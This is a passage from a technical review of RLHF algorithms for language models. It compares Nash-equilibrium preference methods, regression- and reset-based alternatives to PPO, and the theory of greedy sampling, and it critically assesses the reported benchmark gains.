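A response that wins half the time should keep its probability. In the theorem, $\eta$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, but the experiments use $\eta=1000$. At that value, an exact update would make a response with a 60% win rate $e^{100}$ times as likely, so in practice the optimiser's learning rate and the length of training determine how far the policy moves.

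Direct Nash optimisation (DNO), from Rosset and colleagues' *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024), fits the difference between two responses' win rates with a logistic loss. The practical version keeps only pairs with a large gap in quality and treats the better response as certain to win, which turns the loss into DPO's. This requires rescaling the win rates, because they lie between 0 and 1 and the original target therefore can't exceed $\sigma(1)$, about 73%.

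Iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO) avoids estimating win rates. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, sample two responses from the current policy, label the pair and minimise

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)}-\eta\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}-(1-\eta\beta)\log\frac{\pi_t(y_w)}{\pi_t(y_l)}-\frac{\eta}{2}\right)^2.$$

One label is enough because the other response is drawn at random from $\pi_t$, so the outcome is an unbiased estimate of the win rate against $\pi_t$. The estimate becomes biased if the code picks the best and worst of several samples.

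Extragradient methods instead deal with circling by anticipating the opponent's move. They compute a provisional next policy, then return to the current policy and update it against the provisional one. Munos and colleagues note that such methods can converge in the last iterate, in some settings exponentially fast. Extragradient preference optimisation (2025) applies the idea to language models.

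### Nash-MD against a reward-model baseline

Munos and colleagues compared Nash-MD with the standard pipeline on summaries of Reddit posts, but used a simpler policy-gradient method instead of PPO. They trained a reward model and a pairwise preference model, each with 3 billion parameters, on the same 92,820 comparisons. They used PaLM 2 Large, a much larger language model, to judge the policies. In the table, a mixing weight of 0 means playing against the current policy, and 1 means playing against the starting model.

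| Policy | Win rate over starting model | Win rate over reward-model policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 99.0% | – |
| Self-play, weight 0 | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| Nash-MD, 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| Nash-MD, 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% |
| Nash-MD, 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| Nash-MD, 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| Nash-MD, 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% |
| Nash-MD, 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| Best response, weight 1 | 94.3% | 14.8% |

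The best of the six Nash-MD versions wins almost 60% of comparisons against the reward-model policy, but the six average 48%. Win rates also rise and fall between neighbouring weights by more than the sampling error of about 2 points, which suggests that results vary by several points between training runs. Choosing the best version after seeing the results therefore overstates how well Nash-MD performs.

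The preference model may also account for some of the improvement, since its peak accuracy on held-out comparisons was about 78%, against 76% for the reward model. Munos and colleagues say this makes a fair comparison difficult, and that they did not set out to show that either approach is better.

The policy trained only to beat the starting model did worst against that model, probably because it had learned to exploit the preference model's errors. Removing the reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation, because a learned preference function can also be wrong.

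### SPPO against iterative DPO

Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for three rounds each with SPPO, DPO and IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss. All three methods used the same preference model, PairRM, which has 0.4 billion parameters, to compare responses. The table also includes Snorkel, a published model trained using iterative DPO with the same starting model, prompts and preference model.

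| Model after three rounds | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.1% | 12.6% | 41.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 22.3% | – | 32.3% |
| Iterative IPO | 20.1% | – | 37.5% |
| Snorkel (iterative DPO) | 26.4% | 20.7% | 36.8% |
| SPPO | 28.5% | 23.3% | 42.7% |

SPPO's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 shrinks from 6.2 points to 2.1 when the DPO baseline is Snorkel. The difference on GSM8K is more convincing, because both DPO models lost at least 5 points of mathematical accuracy and SPPO lost none.

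The theorem concerns win rates under the preference function used in training, here PairRM, so the closest test uses PairRM as the judge. On that test, SPPO beat DPO in every round but lost to IPO in the last. Wu and colleagues think IPO was exploiting PairRM's bias toward long answers. They may well be right, but that would mean a policy can do better in the game while becoming worse for users.

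The game may not explain SPPO's gains either. Estimating win rates from two responses instead of five lowered the final AlpacaEval 2 score by only 0.3 points, so a precise estimate of how a response does against the current policy hardly matters. Unlike DPO's loss, SPPO's is pointwise, which might protect abilities such as mathematics even if preferences had no cycles.

### DNO as iterative DPO with a teacher

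In the original DNO study, a 7B model reached a 33% length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 after training in which GPT-4 Turbo rated the responses and supplied example answers. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) re-implemented the practical version of DNO in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. GPT-4o rated the training responses, supplied example answers and judged the results. Three rounds of training raised Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against GPT-4o's answers from 31.7% to 45.3%, and a Mistral 7B model's from 6.8% to 18.4%.

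Using the same model as teacher and judge probably inflates these gains. Tsai and colleagues cite a study that found an average bias of about 24% towards students trained on the judge's own data, and 3–9% when the judge and the model that generated the data only belong to the same family. Substantial gains of about 8 and 10 points remained when larger Llama and Mistral models did the rating instead. These models are weaker raters, which could explain part of the drop.

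These results are hard to credit to the game. Removing the teacher's answers, removing the replay of pairs from earlier rounds, or accepting only pairs in which the teacher's answer won each lowered the score by 6 to 10 points, and none of these design choices comes from the theorem. Varying the number of sampled responses from one to seven changed the score by at most 2.1 points. The study has no usable baseline from another online algorithm, because its versions of online DPO and SPPO, for which only the learning rate was tuned, ended up worse than the starting model. All its results come from single runs.

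### INPO and the cost of exploring a game

Starting from a Llama-3-8B model, INPO reached 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and 37.8% on Arena-Hard, at least 27.7% higher in relative terms than the online methods that Zhang and colleagues compared it with. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) later made a more controlled comparison in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*. They trained INPO and XPO (online DPO with an exploration bonus) from the same model with the same prompts and labeller.

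They also proved that INPO can fail to explore, much as online DPO can. In their example, the duality gap stays large until the number of samples is of order $e^{1/(4\beta)}$, which is about $10^{43}$ at the $\beta$ of 0.0025 used in their main INPO run. INPO still improved a great deal in three rounds, so the worst case is a poor guide to typical prompts.

Their remedy, exploratory Nash preference optimisation (ENPO), repeats three steps:

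1. It samples pairs with one response from an earlier policy and one from a separate explorer policy, and estimates how often each response beats the current policy.
2. It fits the next policy to these win rates, with an added supervised loss on the current policy's own responses to keep the update small.
3. It chooses a new explorer whose responses would best expose disagreements between the new policy and alternatives that still fit the data.

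The regret grows as $\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds, without a factor exponential in $1/\beta$. But round $t$ uses on the order of $t^3$ labels. Halving the average regret takes four times as many rounds and therefore about 256 times as many labels, instead of the usual four times as many. A second algorithm, BENPO, has regret that grows only as $\log T$, but it has to solve the whole game exactly in each round.

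The version for language models, DENPO, replaces the third step with a DPO-style loss. The exact solution of the objective behind that loss is

$$\hat\pi_t\;\propto\;\pi_{t-1}\left(\frac{\pi_t}{\pi_{t-1}}\right)^{1/b},$$

where $b$ is a tuning constant. This explorer exaggerates the latest change in the policy if $b$ is below 1, and equals the current policy if $b=1$. It no longer measures what the data leave uncertain, which was its purpose in the theorem.

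The table gives means and standard deviations over three training runs, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Step size | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 28.6% | 36.4% |
| XPO | – | 40.8 ± 0.6% | 45.3 ± 2.6% |
| INPO | default | 45.8 ± 0.5% | 50.8 ± 1.9% |
| INPO | 8 × default | 26.8 ± 1.6% | 17.7 ± 5.4% |
| DENPO | default | 44.3 ± 0.8% | 50.7 ± 2.1% |
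| DENPO | 8 × default | 47.9 ± 1.5% | 55.1 ± 2.2% |

INPO beats XPO by about 5 points on both benchmarks, but the labels came from a Skywork reward model, which gives each response a single score. Preferences based on such scores can't be cyclic, so INPO's ability to handle cyclic preferences can't explain the lead. INPO may have done better because XPO drew half its responses from the reference policy, which makes many comparisons too easy to be informative.

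At the default step size, DENPO is no better than INPO, but it tolerates much larger steps. This seems to be due more to the supervised loss than to exploration, although the comparison doesn't separate the two. INPO did best at the smallest step size in the search, so an even smaller one might have helped it. DENPO also uses more than twice as much GPU time per round. When Nan and colleagues gave INPO six rounds to compensate, its best checkpoint scored 45.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 46.5% for DENPO in the matching run.

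### How often preferences are cyclic

The best measurements of cyclic preferences are of language-model judges. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two judges compare answers from sets of three models on the AlpacaEval prompts, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were inconsistent with any ranking on 4% of prompts when the three models differed clearly in quality, and on 8% when they were similar. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figure was 21–23% throughout. A judge that chose at random would produce cycles 25% of the time, so the weaker judge's cycles may be mostly noise and bias. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also found fewer cycles with a stronger judge.

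The cycles disappeared when Xu, Ruis and colleagues averaged over prompts. Among 20 models, no three had overall win rates that formed a cycle. This doesn't rule out useful gains on individual prompts, but it gives little reason to expect cycles among policies trained on a strong judge's preferences.

Some cycles may reflect real conflicts between standards. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a model's cyclic choices can come from a mixture of several consistent rankings, as a divided population's can. Tests of general preference models introduce such conflicts deliberately. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) uses UltraFeedback's separate ratings to create cycles, deciding one comparison on honesty and the next on helpfulness. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) uses a similar method and finds that models learn which response beats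 all the others before they learn the cycle among the rest. These tests show that a pairwise model can represent cycles, but they don't measure how often labellers produce them.

As evidence that human preferences can be cyclic, the papers behind these algorithms mostly cite older psychology research, such as Tversky's 1969 experiments on choices between gambles. Zhang and colleagues and Ye and colleagues also point out that Bradley-Terry reward models predict only about 70% of human labels. This is weak evidence for cycles, because even the true reward function would predict only 70% of the labels if people chose the better response in a typical pair 70% of the time.

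An indirect test is to train a Bradley-Terry model and a pairwise preference model on the same data, since only the pairwise model can represent cyclic preferences. The pairwise model scored about 2 points higher on Munos and colleagues' summary data. Ye and colleagues made the same comparison with two base models and measured accuracy on RewardBench.

| Base model | Type | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
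|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Bradley-Terry | 95.0% | 40.8% | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| Gemma 2B | Pairwise | 96.0% | 40.5% | 82.8% | 80.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | Bradley-Terry | 99.4% | 65.0% | 87.7% | 87.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | Pairwise | 98.9% | 65.2% | 89.5% | 94.8% |

The only large gains are in reasoning (mathematics and code), where preference cycles are least plausible because one answer is usually correct and the other isn't. A pairwise model can probably detect mistakes more easily because it takes both solutions as input. A developer could get that benefit by using such a model to label data for ordinary DPO.

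## Keeping the reward model and replacing the policy optimiser

PPO, the usual way to train a policy against a fitted reward model, uses a lot of memory. According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), it keeps four networks in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a value network, which predicts the final reward from an unfinished response. PPO makes a token more likely when the response is better than the value network predicted. It also clips each update, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction, often 20%. The four algorithms below keep a standard reward model and change part of this procedure, so PPO is their natural baseline.

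### REBEL: policy optimisation as regression

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, turn each policy update into a least-squares problem. In round $t$, the goal is to raise the reward while staying close in KL to the current policy $\pi_t$. The exact solution multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\eta r}$ and rescales, where $\eta$ is a step size. As in DPO, the rescaling constant cancels between two responses to the same prompt. REBEL therefore samples two responses, scores both and minimises

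$$\sum_{(x,y,y')}\left(\frac1\eta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right]-\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big]\right)^2.$$

Suppose $\eta=1$ and the reward model scores $y$ 2 points above $y'$. REBEL's fit is exact when the odds of $y$ against $y'$ have risen by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. If the gap is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1. Online DPO would give both pairs the same label, so it ignores the size of the gap. REBEL needs no value network or clipping.

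The theorem assumes that the regression's mean squared error is at most $\varepsilon$ in every round. One of the $T$ policies then satisfies

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\lesssim\sqrt{\frac1T}+\sqrt{C\varepsilon}, \qquad C=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)},$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of the second response, which can come from a data set or from the current policy. This is single-policy coverage without pessimism, but $J$ here is the average score from the reward model. A policy that exploits the reward model's errors satisfies the theorem just as well as a good one, so the guarantee gives no protection against over-optimisation and does not bound the number of human labels.

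Gao and colleagues expect the regression to work well because language models are flexible, but in one of their own experiments the model can't come close to fitting the regression targets. In the first round with a Llama model, they set $\eta$ to a million, so fitting a reward gap of 0.01 would require changing the log-probability ratio by 10,000. Such a large $\eta$ makes the part of the loss that is quadratic in the log-probabilities almost vanish. Minimising the rest raises the probability of the better response and lowers that of the worse one in proportion to their reward gap, which is nearly an ordinary policy gradient.

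### REBEL against PPO and DPO

In the main test, three sizes of Pythia, an older family of open models, summarised Reddit posts from the TL;DR data set. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to a human-written one. RLOO is a simple policy-gradient method that replaces the value network with the average reward of other responses to the same prompt.

| Method | 1.4B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
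|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.9% | 28.2% | 45.2% |
| DPO | 42.7% | 53.7% | 68.4% |
| Online DPO | 47.2% | 63.1% | – |
| PPO | 51.7% | 67.4% | 77.6% |
| RLOO, four responses | – | – | 77.9% |
| REBEL | 55.1% | 70.2% | 78.1% |

REBEL beats PPO by 3.4 and 2.8 points at the two smaller model sizes, averaged over three seeds. Based on the variation between seeds, each lead has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so REBEL was probably better in this setup. It also moved slightly further from the reference policy, which may explain some of the lead. At 6.9B the three best methods are tied, and the PPO and RLOO scores at that size come from other papers. REBEL beats offline DPO by 10 to 17 points, but PPO also has most of that lead over DPO.

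Gao and colleagues isolated the effect of using reward gaps by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO and with the first round of REBEL on the same pairs, the best and worst of five responses. REBEL had a length-controlled score of 48.3% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 44.9% for DPO, but the difference was only 0.2 points without length control and 0.5 points on Arena-Hard. Two more rounds of REBEL raised its length-controlled score to 49.7% but lowered its Arena-Hard score from 34.5% to 30.0%.

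### Dataset resets

PPO always starts a response from the prompt. DR-PO, the algorithm in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (Chang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), instead picks a response from a data set, cuts it at a random point and lets the policy write the rest. The reward model scores the result, and PPO updates the policy as usual.

Resets let the policy train on the later parts of good answers. Suppose a good answer takes ten choices, each of which the policy gets right half the time. The policy succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts when it starts from the prompt, but once in four when it starts after eight correct choices, so it can learn much sooner from the reward model's scores how to finish well.

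Unlike REBEL's theorem, DR-PO's bounds the gap in true reward and includes the error of the maximum likelihood reward model. With suitable settings, the paper states that the numbers of labelled comparisons and unlabelled responses needed grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$ for a target gap of $\varepsilon$. Chang and colleagues describe their assumption as single-policy coverage, but it has a second part. The starting model must also cover every policy whose KL divergence from it, at each token, is at most

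$$B=\frac{108\,H^4r_{\max}^3\log^3 C_{\text{ST}}}{\varepsilon^3},$$

where $H$ is the number of tokens, $r_{\max}$ the largest total reward and $C_{\text{ST}}$ the coverage coefficient of the target policy at single tokens. For 53-token summaries, with $r_{\max}=1$, $\log C_{\text{ST}}=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, $B$ is about 850 billion. If the starting model gives every token a probability of at least $10^{-20}$, no policy can have a divergence above 46 at any token. The condition therefore includes every policy, and the coverage coefficient in the bound is enormous. Since that coefficient also depends on $\varepsilon$, the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate hides much of the cost.

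The proof also uses natural policy gradient, an older method that limits how much each step changes the policy's probabilities, while the experiments use PPO. The partial responses come from the starting model in the proof, but from human-written summaries in the summarisation experiments.

On TL;DR with the 2.8B Pythia model, DR-PO won 70.2% of comparisons with human-written summaries, PPO 62.3% and DPO 52.6%. DR-PO and PPO ended at nearly the same KL divergence, so DR-PO's lead does not come from moving further. More resets generally helped, as a single-seed test shows:

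| Share of responses that start from a reset | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 0% (PPO) | 60.7% |
| 25% | 61.7% |
| 50% | 66.5% |
| 75% | 64.3% |
| 100% | 68.5% |

The size of DR-PO's lead depends on the PPO baseline. In the REBEL study, which six of DR-PO's designers also worked on, PPO scored 67.4% with a 2.8B Pythia model on the same task. Against that score, DR-PO's lead would shrink from 7.9 points to 2.8. The comparison is rough because the two studies' starting models scored differently, and the policies in the REBEL study moved much further from their starting models.

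Training on fragments of human summaries doesn't seem to have made the policy worse at other material. On news articles it had not trained on, DR-PO won 12.0% of comparisons, compared with 8.5% for PPO and 10.5% for a model given supervised training on news summaries. Chang and colleagues report that DR-PO beat PPO and DPO on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogue data with models of 125 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. DR-PO and PPO improved by similar amounts between 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters.

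### Token-level rewards from DPO

PPO normally receives the reward model's score only at the last token. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, spread a reward over the whole response. They first train a DPO model $\pi_{\text{dpo}}$ on the comparisons, then run PPO with the following reward for token $h$ of $H$:

$$\beta_1\log\frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y_h\mid x,y_{<h})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h\mid x,y_{<h})}-\beta_2\log\frac{\pi(y_h\mid x,y_{<h})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h\mid x,y_{<h})}+\mathbf 1[h=H]\,\beta_3\,\hat r(x,y).$$

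Reinforced token optimisation (RTO) uses a reward with three terms. The first rewards tokens that DPO made more likely, the second is the usual KL penalty, and the third is the ordinary reward model's score.

One of RTO's two theoretical results shows that finding the best response can take exponentially fewer attempts when the learner sees a true reward for every token. Human comparisons don't provide such rewards, so RTO has to infer them from the same labels that PPO's reward model uses. The other result bounds the suboptimality gap when rewards are linear in fixed features, using an elliptical penalty like the one in pessimistic MLE. The code omits this penalty. The theorem also assumes a policy that is exactly optimal for the learned reward, so it can't explain why token-level rewards would help PPO find such a policy.

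The experiments are better evidence on that question. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and style-controlled win rates on Arena-Hard for a Llama-3-8B model trained with UltraFeedback. The last three rows are variants of RTO: the first two delay its token rewards, and the third changes the total reward.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.2% | 9.2% |
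| DPO | 17.4% | 13.2% |
| SimPO | 25.5% | 14.5% |
| PPO | 19.5% | 16.2% |
| RTO | 27.0% | 20.3% |
| RTO, token rewards moved to the end of each sentence | 23.8% | 19.0% |
| RTO, all rewards moved to the last token | 21.1% | 13.1% |
| RTO, DPO rewards subtracted again at the last token | 27.5% | 19.2% |

Moving the whole reward to the last token lowers RTO's score by 6 to 7 points, although the total reward for each response stays the same. In the final row, the total equals the ordinary reward model's score, and RTO does about as well as before. DPO's token rewards therefore seem to help by arriving early, not by measuring the response's quality more accurately. The likely reason is that PPO estimates a token's effect from the value network's later prediction errors, whose weight falls by 5% with each token. A reward 100 tokens later gets a weight of only 0.6%, so the estimates for early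 tokens depend almost entirely on the value network being accurate.

Zhong and colleagues also found that RTO matched PPO's AlpacaEval 2 score with about an eighth of the data. That comparison is only informative if their PPO baseline was well trained, and it may not have been. In their TL;DR test with a 2.8B Pythia model, the PPO-trained model won only 41% of comparisons with the model it started from, so training had apparently made it worse. In the REBEL study, PPO raised a similar model's win rate against human summaries from 28% to 67%. However, the TL;DR test used only 100 samples per comparison, and PPO did improve on its starting model in the Llama experiment. Still, the 6-to-7-point effect of reward timing is better evidence for RTO than its lead over PPO.

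### KL-regularised Q-learning

Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, train the policy by predicting rewards. Let $s$ be the prompt and the tokens so far. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected future reward, less future KL penalties, if the next token is $a$. For the best KL-regularised policy it has a simple form, which their algorithm, KLQ, uses throughout training:

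$$Q_\theta(s,a)=\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}+V_\theta(s).$$

Here $\tau$ is the weight of the KL penalty and $V_\theta$ is a value network on top of the policy. KLQ fits $Q_\theta$ to estimates of the actual outcome with a squared loss. When a token leads to a better outcome than predicted, raising that token's probability improves the fit, so KLQ needs no separate policy objective.

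The theorem is that exact minimisation produces the same sequence of policies as a modified PPO, which replaces clipping with a KL penalty for moving away from the previous policy. The weight of that penalty is $\tau(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ sets how far each prediction target moves towards the observed outcome. The experiments use $\alpha=1$, which makes the weight zero. The theorem also gives no bound on the number of labels needed or on the distance from the best policy.

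With Pythia-1B on TL;DR and Anthropic's dialogue data, KLQ and PPO reached about the same reward at the same KL divergence. This is a good result for KLQ, because the settings came from a PPO implementation. GPT-4o mini preferred KLQ's responses at every KL weight tested, but it judged only 32 prompts per data set, which gives a win rate near 50% a standard error of almost 9 percentage points. The same prompts were also reused for every weight, so the agreement across weights is weaker evidence than it would be with different prompts.

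### Memory, time and tuning

| Method | Reported lead over PPO | Networks | Generation | New setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL | 0.5 to 3.4 points, TL;DR | No value network | Two responses per prompt | $\eta$ |
| DR-PO | 7.9 points, TL;DR | Same as PPO | Only the rest of a response | Share of resets |
| RTO | 7.5 points, AlpacaEval 2 | Adds a DPO model | Same as PPO | $\beta_1$ |
| KLQ | None in reward | Same as PPO | Same as PPO | None in the experiments |

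In measurements with 2.8B models, REBEL took less time and memory than PPO, and DPO took less than REBEL. RLOO with two responses per prompt used about as much time and memory as REBEL, but scored 74.2% at 6.9B against REBEL's 78.1%. REBEL's lack of a value network is no longer unusual, since group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training reasoning, also does without one by comparing several responses to the same prompt.

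Tuning could cancel out REBEL's main saving. Gao and colleagues call it easier to tune than PPO because it adds only one hyperparameter, $\eta$. But at 2.8B its win rate was 59.9% with $\eta=0.7$, 70.2% with $\eta=1$ and 62.5% with $\eta=2$. The win rates at 0.7 and 2 are below both PPO's 67.4% and online DPO's 63.1%. The policy trained with $\eta=1$ also ended about twice as far from the reference policy as the other two, which is unexpected for a middle value, so something besides $\eta$ may have differed between these runs.

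DR-PO is the easiest change for someone who already runs PPO, since it only changes where generation starts and worked with PPO's settings, but it requires a set of good responses. RTO needs a DPO run first and then keeps five networks in memory. In the Llama experiment those five totalled about 26 billion parameters, compared with 32 billion for PPO's four, because RTO used 1B reward and value networks where PPO used 8B ones. PPO could use smaller networks too, so the smaller total isn't specific to RTO.

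### Later uses

*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) later compared REBEL with PPO, GRPO and a newer regression method, A*-PO, on mathematics problems, using two data sets and three models. All four improved at a similar rate per training step, so REBEL did not learn faster here despite its small quality lead on summaries. It also needed much more memory than A*-PO. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) builds on REBEL to make alignment more robust to changes in the data.

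*Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) analyses a closely related method that fits each response's log-probability ratio to its reward by squared regression. It approximates the rescaling constant by the average reward instead of cancelling it with a second response. This approximation is accurate only when rewards vary little relative to the KL weight. According to the paper, the large Chinese production models Kimi K1.5 and K2 were trained with this method. That is good evidence that reward regression works at scale, though not that it beats PPO.

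Resets are now also used for reasoning tasks, where a program can check the final answer. *BREAD* (2025) starts from part of an expert's solution when the model rarely succeeds alone, and searches for a short hint that brings the success rate into a chosen range. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) restarts from the model's own failed attempts, either at a random step or just before the first error the model finds. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) replays the beginnings of earlier attempts, including those of coding agents, and leaves the replayed tokens out of the loss because the current policy did not generate them.

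## Why the plain method is hard to beat

Many of the gains described in earlier sections shrink or disappear against a well-tuned baseline. Theoretical work since 2025 helps explain why. With a KL penalty, a learner can fit the reward by maximum likelihood and train on the result without adding optimism or pessimism, and its guarantee improves with data as fast as those of the more elaborate algorithms. But this guarantee is weakest at the settings developers normally use, so it explains only some of the plain method's success.

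### Acting on the current estimate

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple online loop. In each round, the current policy and the reference policy each generate a response to the same prompt, and a labeller compares the two. The algorithm refits the reward to all the comparisons so far, then takes the best KL-regularised policy for that estimate as its next policy. The method is "greedy" because it uses the reward estimate without adjustment. The policy still samples its responses at random instead of always giving the top-scoring one.

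For Bradley-Terry preferences and true rewards between 0 and 1, the argument has four steps:

1. Every candidate policy is the reference policy reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, so
$$e^{-1/\beta}\le\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le e^{1/\beta}.$$
The policy can never abandon a response completely, and data from one candidate policy cover what any other candidate would write.
2. An error in the estimated reward costs only its square:
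$$J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)\le\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi'}\big[(\hat r(x,y)-r^*(x,y))^2\big],$$
where $J_\beta$ is the average reward minus the KL penalty, $\pi^*_\beta$ is the policy that maximises it, and $\pi'$ is the best policy for some reward between $\hat r$ and $r^*$. Near the top of a smooth objective, small errors have no first-order effect.
3. The mean squared error of maximum likelihood on the responses in the data falls as $1/n$.
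4. By the first step, the error on the responses of $\pi'$ is at most a constant multiple of the error on the data. The gap therefore also falls as $1/n$. Adding up $1/t$ over $T$ rounds gives a regret of about $\log T$, apart from further logarithmic factors.

Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, one has a reward 0.5 higher, and $\beta=1$. Overestimating the difference by 0.2 lowers the KL-regularized objective by 0.0045, and overestimating it by 0.1 lowers it by 0.0012, about a quarter as much. Without a KL penalty, the policy would always choose the response with the higher estimated reward, so an error would have no effect until it reversed the order, and would then reduce the reward by the full 0.5.

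The number of comparisons needed for a gap of $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon$ here, so halving the gap takes twice as many labels instead of four times as many. Earlier algorithms reached the same rates for Bradley-Terry preferences with optimism or pessimism. For general preferences, where the target is a Nash equilibrium, the previous best rates were $1/\varepsilon^2$ and $\sqrt T$.

The fourth step above is a later, shorter version from *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026). It removes an extra factor that the original online proof leaves in the bound. This factor, the eluder dimension, measures how often new data can still contradict a reward function that fits the old data. For linear rewards, it is roughly the number of features.

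### What a small regularised gap leaves out

These rates measure the gap after subtracting the KL penalty from both policies' rewards. A strong penalty makes the target easier to learn partly by lowering the standard. In the two-response example that introduced the KL penalty, the best policy at $\beta=1$ gives the better response only 2.7% of the time, so an algorithm can reach that policy quickly and still almost always answer badly.

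The same distinction explains why the greedy guarantee doesn't contradict Zhu and colleagues' example, where almost all the data compare two poor responses and one unlucky label makes both look good. If we add a fixed KL penalty towards a reference policy that generated those data, then with enough data the best regularised policy also answers almost entirely with the two poor responses, because the reference policy hardly ever generates anything else. Maximum likelihood estimates the difference between those two correctly, so its regularised gap is tiny, even though its answers are still about 1 unit of reward worse than the best available response.

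*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) leaves out the KL penalty and measures the reward lost by choosing the response with the highest fitted reward. Its theorem assumes that, under every reward function in the class, the best response beats every other by at least a fixed margin. The expected loss then falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, and in the online version the total loss stays bounded however long training runs. Once the reward errors are below half the margin, the chosen response is the best one, so greater accuracy cannot reduce the loss further.

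This is encouraging for best-of-$N$ sampling, but the margin assumption is hard to satisfy for text, because most good answers have near-copies that differ by one word and earn almost the same reward. The assumption is more plausible for a short list of clearly different responses than for everything a language model could write.

### The price of a weak KL penalty

The constant in the fourth step grows exponentially as $\beta$ shrinks. For offline data and Bradley-Terry preferences, Wu and colleagues proved that the plain method needs at most

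$$n = \frac{6\,e^{1+2/\beta}}{\beta}\cdot\frac{C\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

comparisons, where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. The coefficient $C$ measures how well the data cover pairs of responses from the reference policy, and equals 1 if that policy wrote them. The table shows the requirement for $C=1$ and a gap of 0.1, before multiplying by the logarithm.

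| $\beta$ | Largest possible increase in a response's probability | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 1,200 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 times | 18,000 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 times | 790 billion |
| 0.05 | 490 million times | $8\times10^{20}$ |

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range for $\beta$ in practice. The limit on the probability ratio depends on the reward range divided by $\beta$, so a wide reward range has a similar effect to a small $\beta$. With rewards between 0 and 5 and $\beta=0.1$, the probability can increase by a factor of up to $e^{50}$.

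Optimistic algorithms avoid this exponential factor, but their regret grows with the eluder dimension $d$. Leaving out the factors that both bounds share, Wang and colleagues compare a regret of $e^{2/\beta}\log T$ for the greedy method with $d$ for optimism. With 4,096 features and 60,000 rounds, the two are equal at a $\beta$ of about 0.34. This figure is rough because the constants are missing, but the optimistic bound is well below the greedy one at the usual settings. For general preferences, Wang and colleagues reduced the exponent in the original greedy bound from as much as $9/\beta$ to $3/\beta$.

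At least some of the exponential sample requirement is real. In Xie and colleagues' two-response example, online DPO has to wait until it samples a response whose probability is $e^{-1/(8\beta)}$, and greedy sampling from a policy close to the reference has the same problem.

The experiments on this trade-off all use artificial problems. Wang and colleagues used three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions, and let the learner observe rewards directly. Over 5,000 rounds and ten seeds, greedy sampling had much lower regret than optimism when the KL penalty was strong or moderate, and higher regret when it was very weak. Wu and colleagues used six responses and tested only the easy case of a strong KL penalty, setting its weight $\beta$ to 1, at least ten times the usual value. Greedy sampling and optimism improved at about the same rate, with greedy sampling slightly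 behind by the end.

Optimism also requires more computation because it needs a measure of uncertainty for every response. For general preferences, Wu and colleagues found the optimistic algorithm of Ye and colleagues too computationally demanding to implement even with six responses, so they replaced it with a tournament among sampled responses.

### Other penalties

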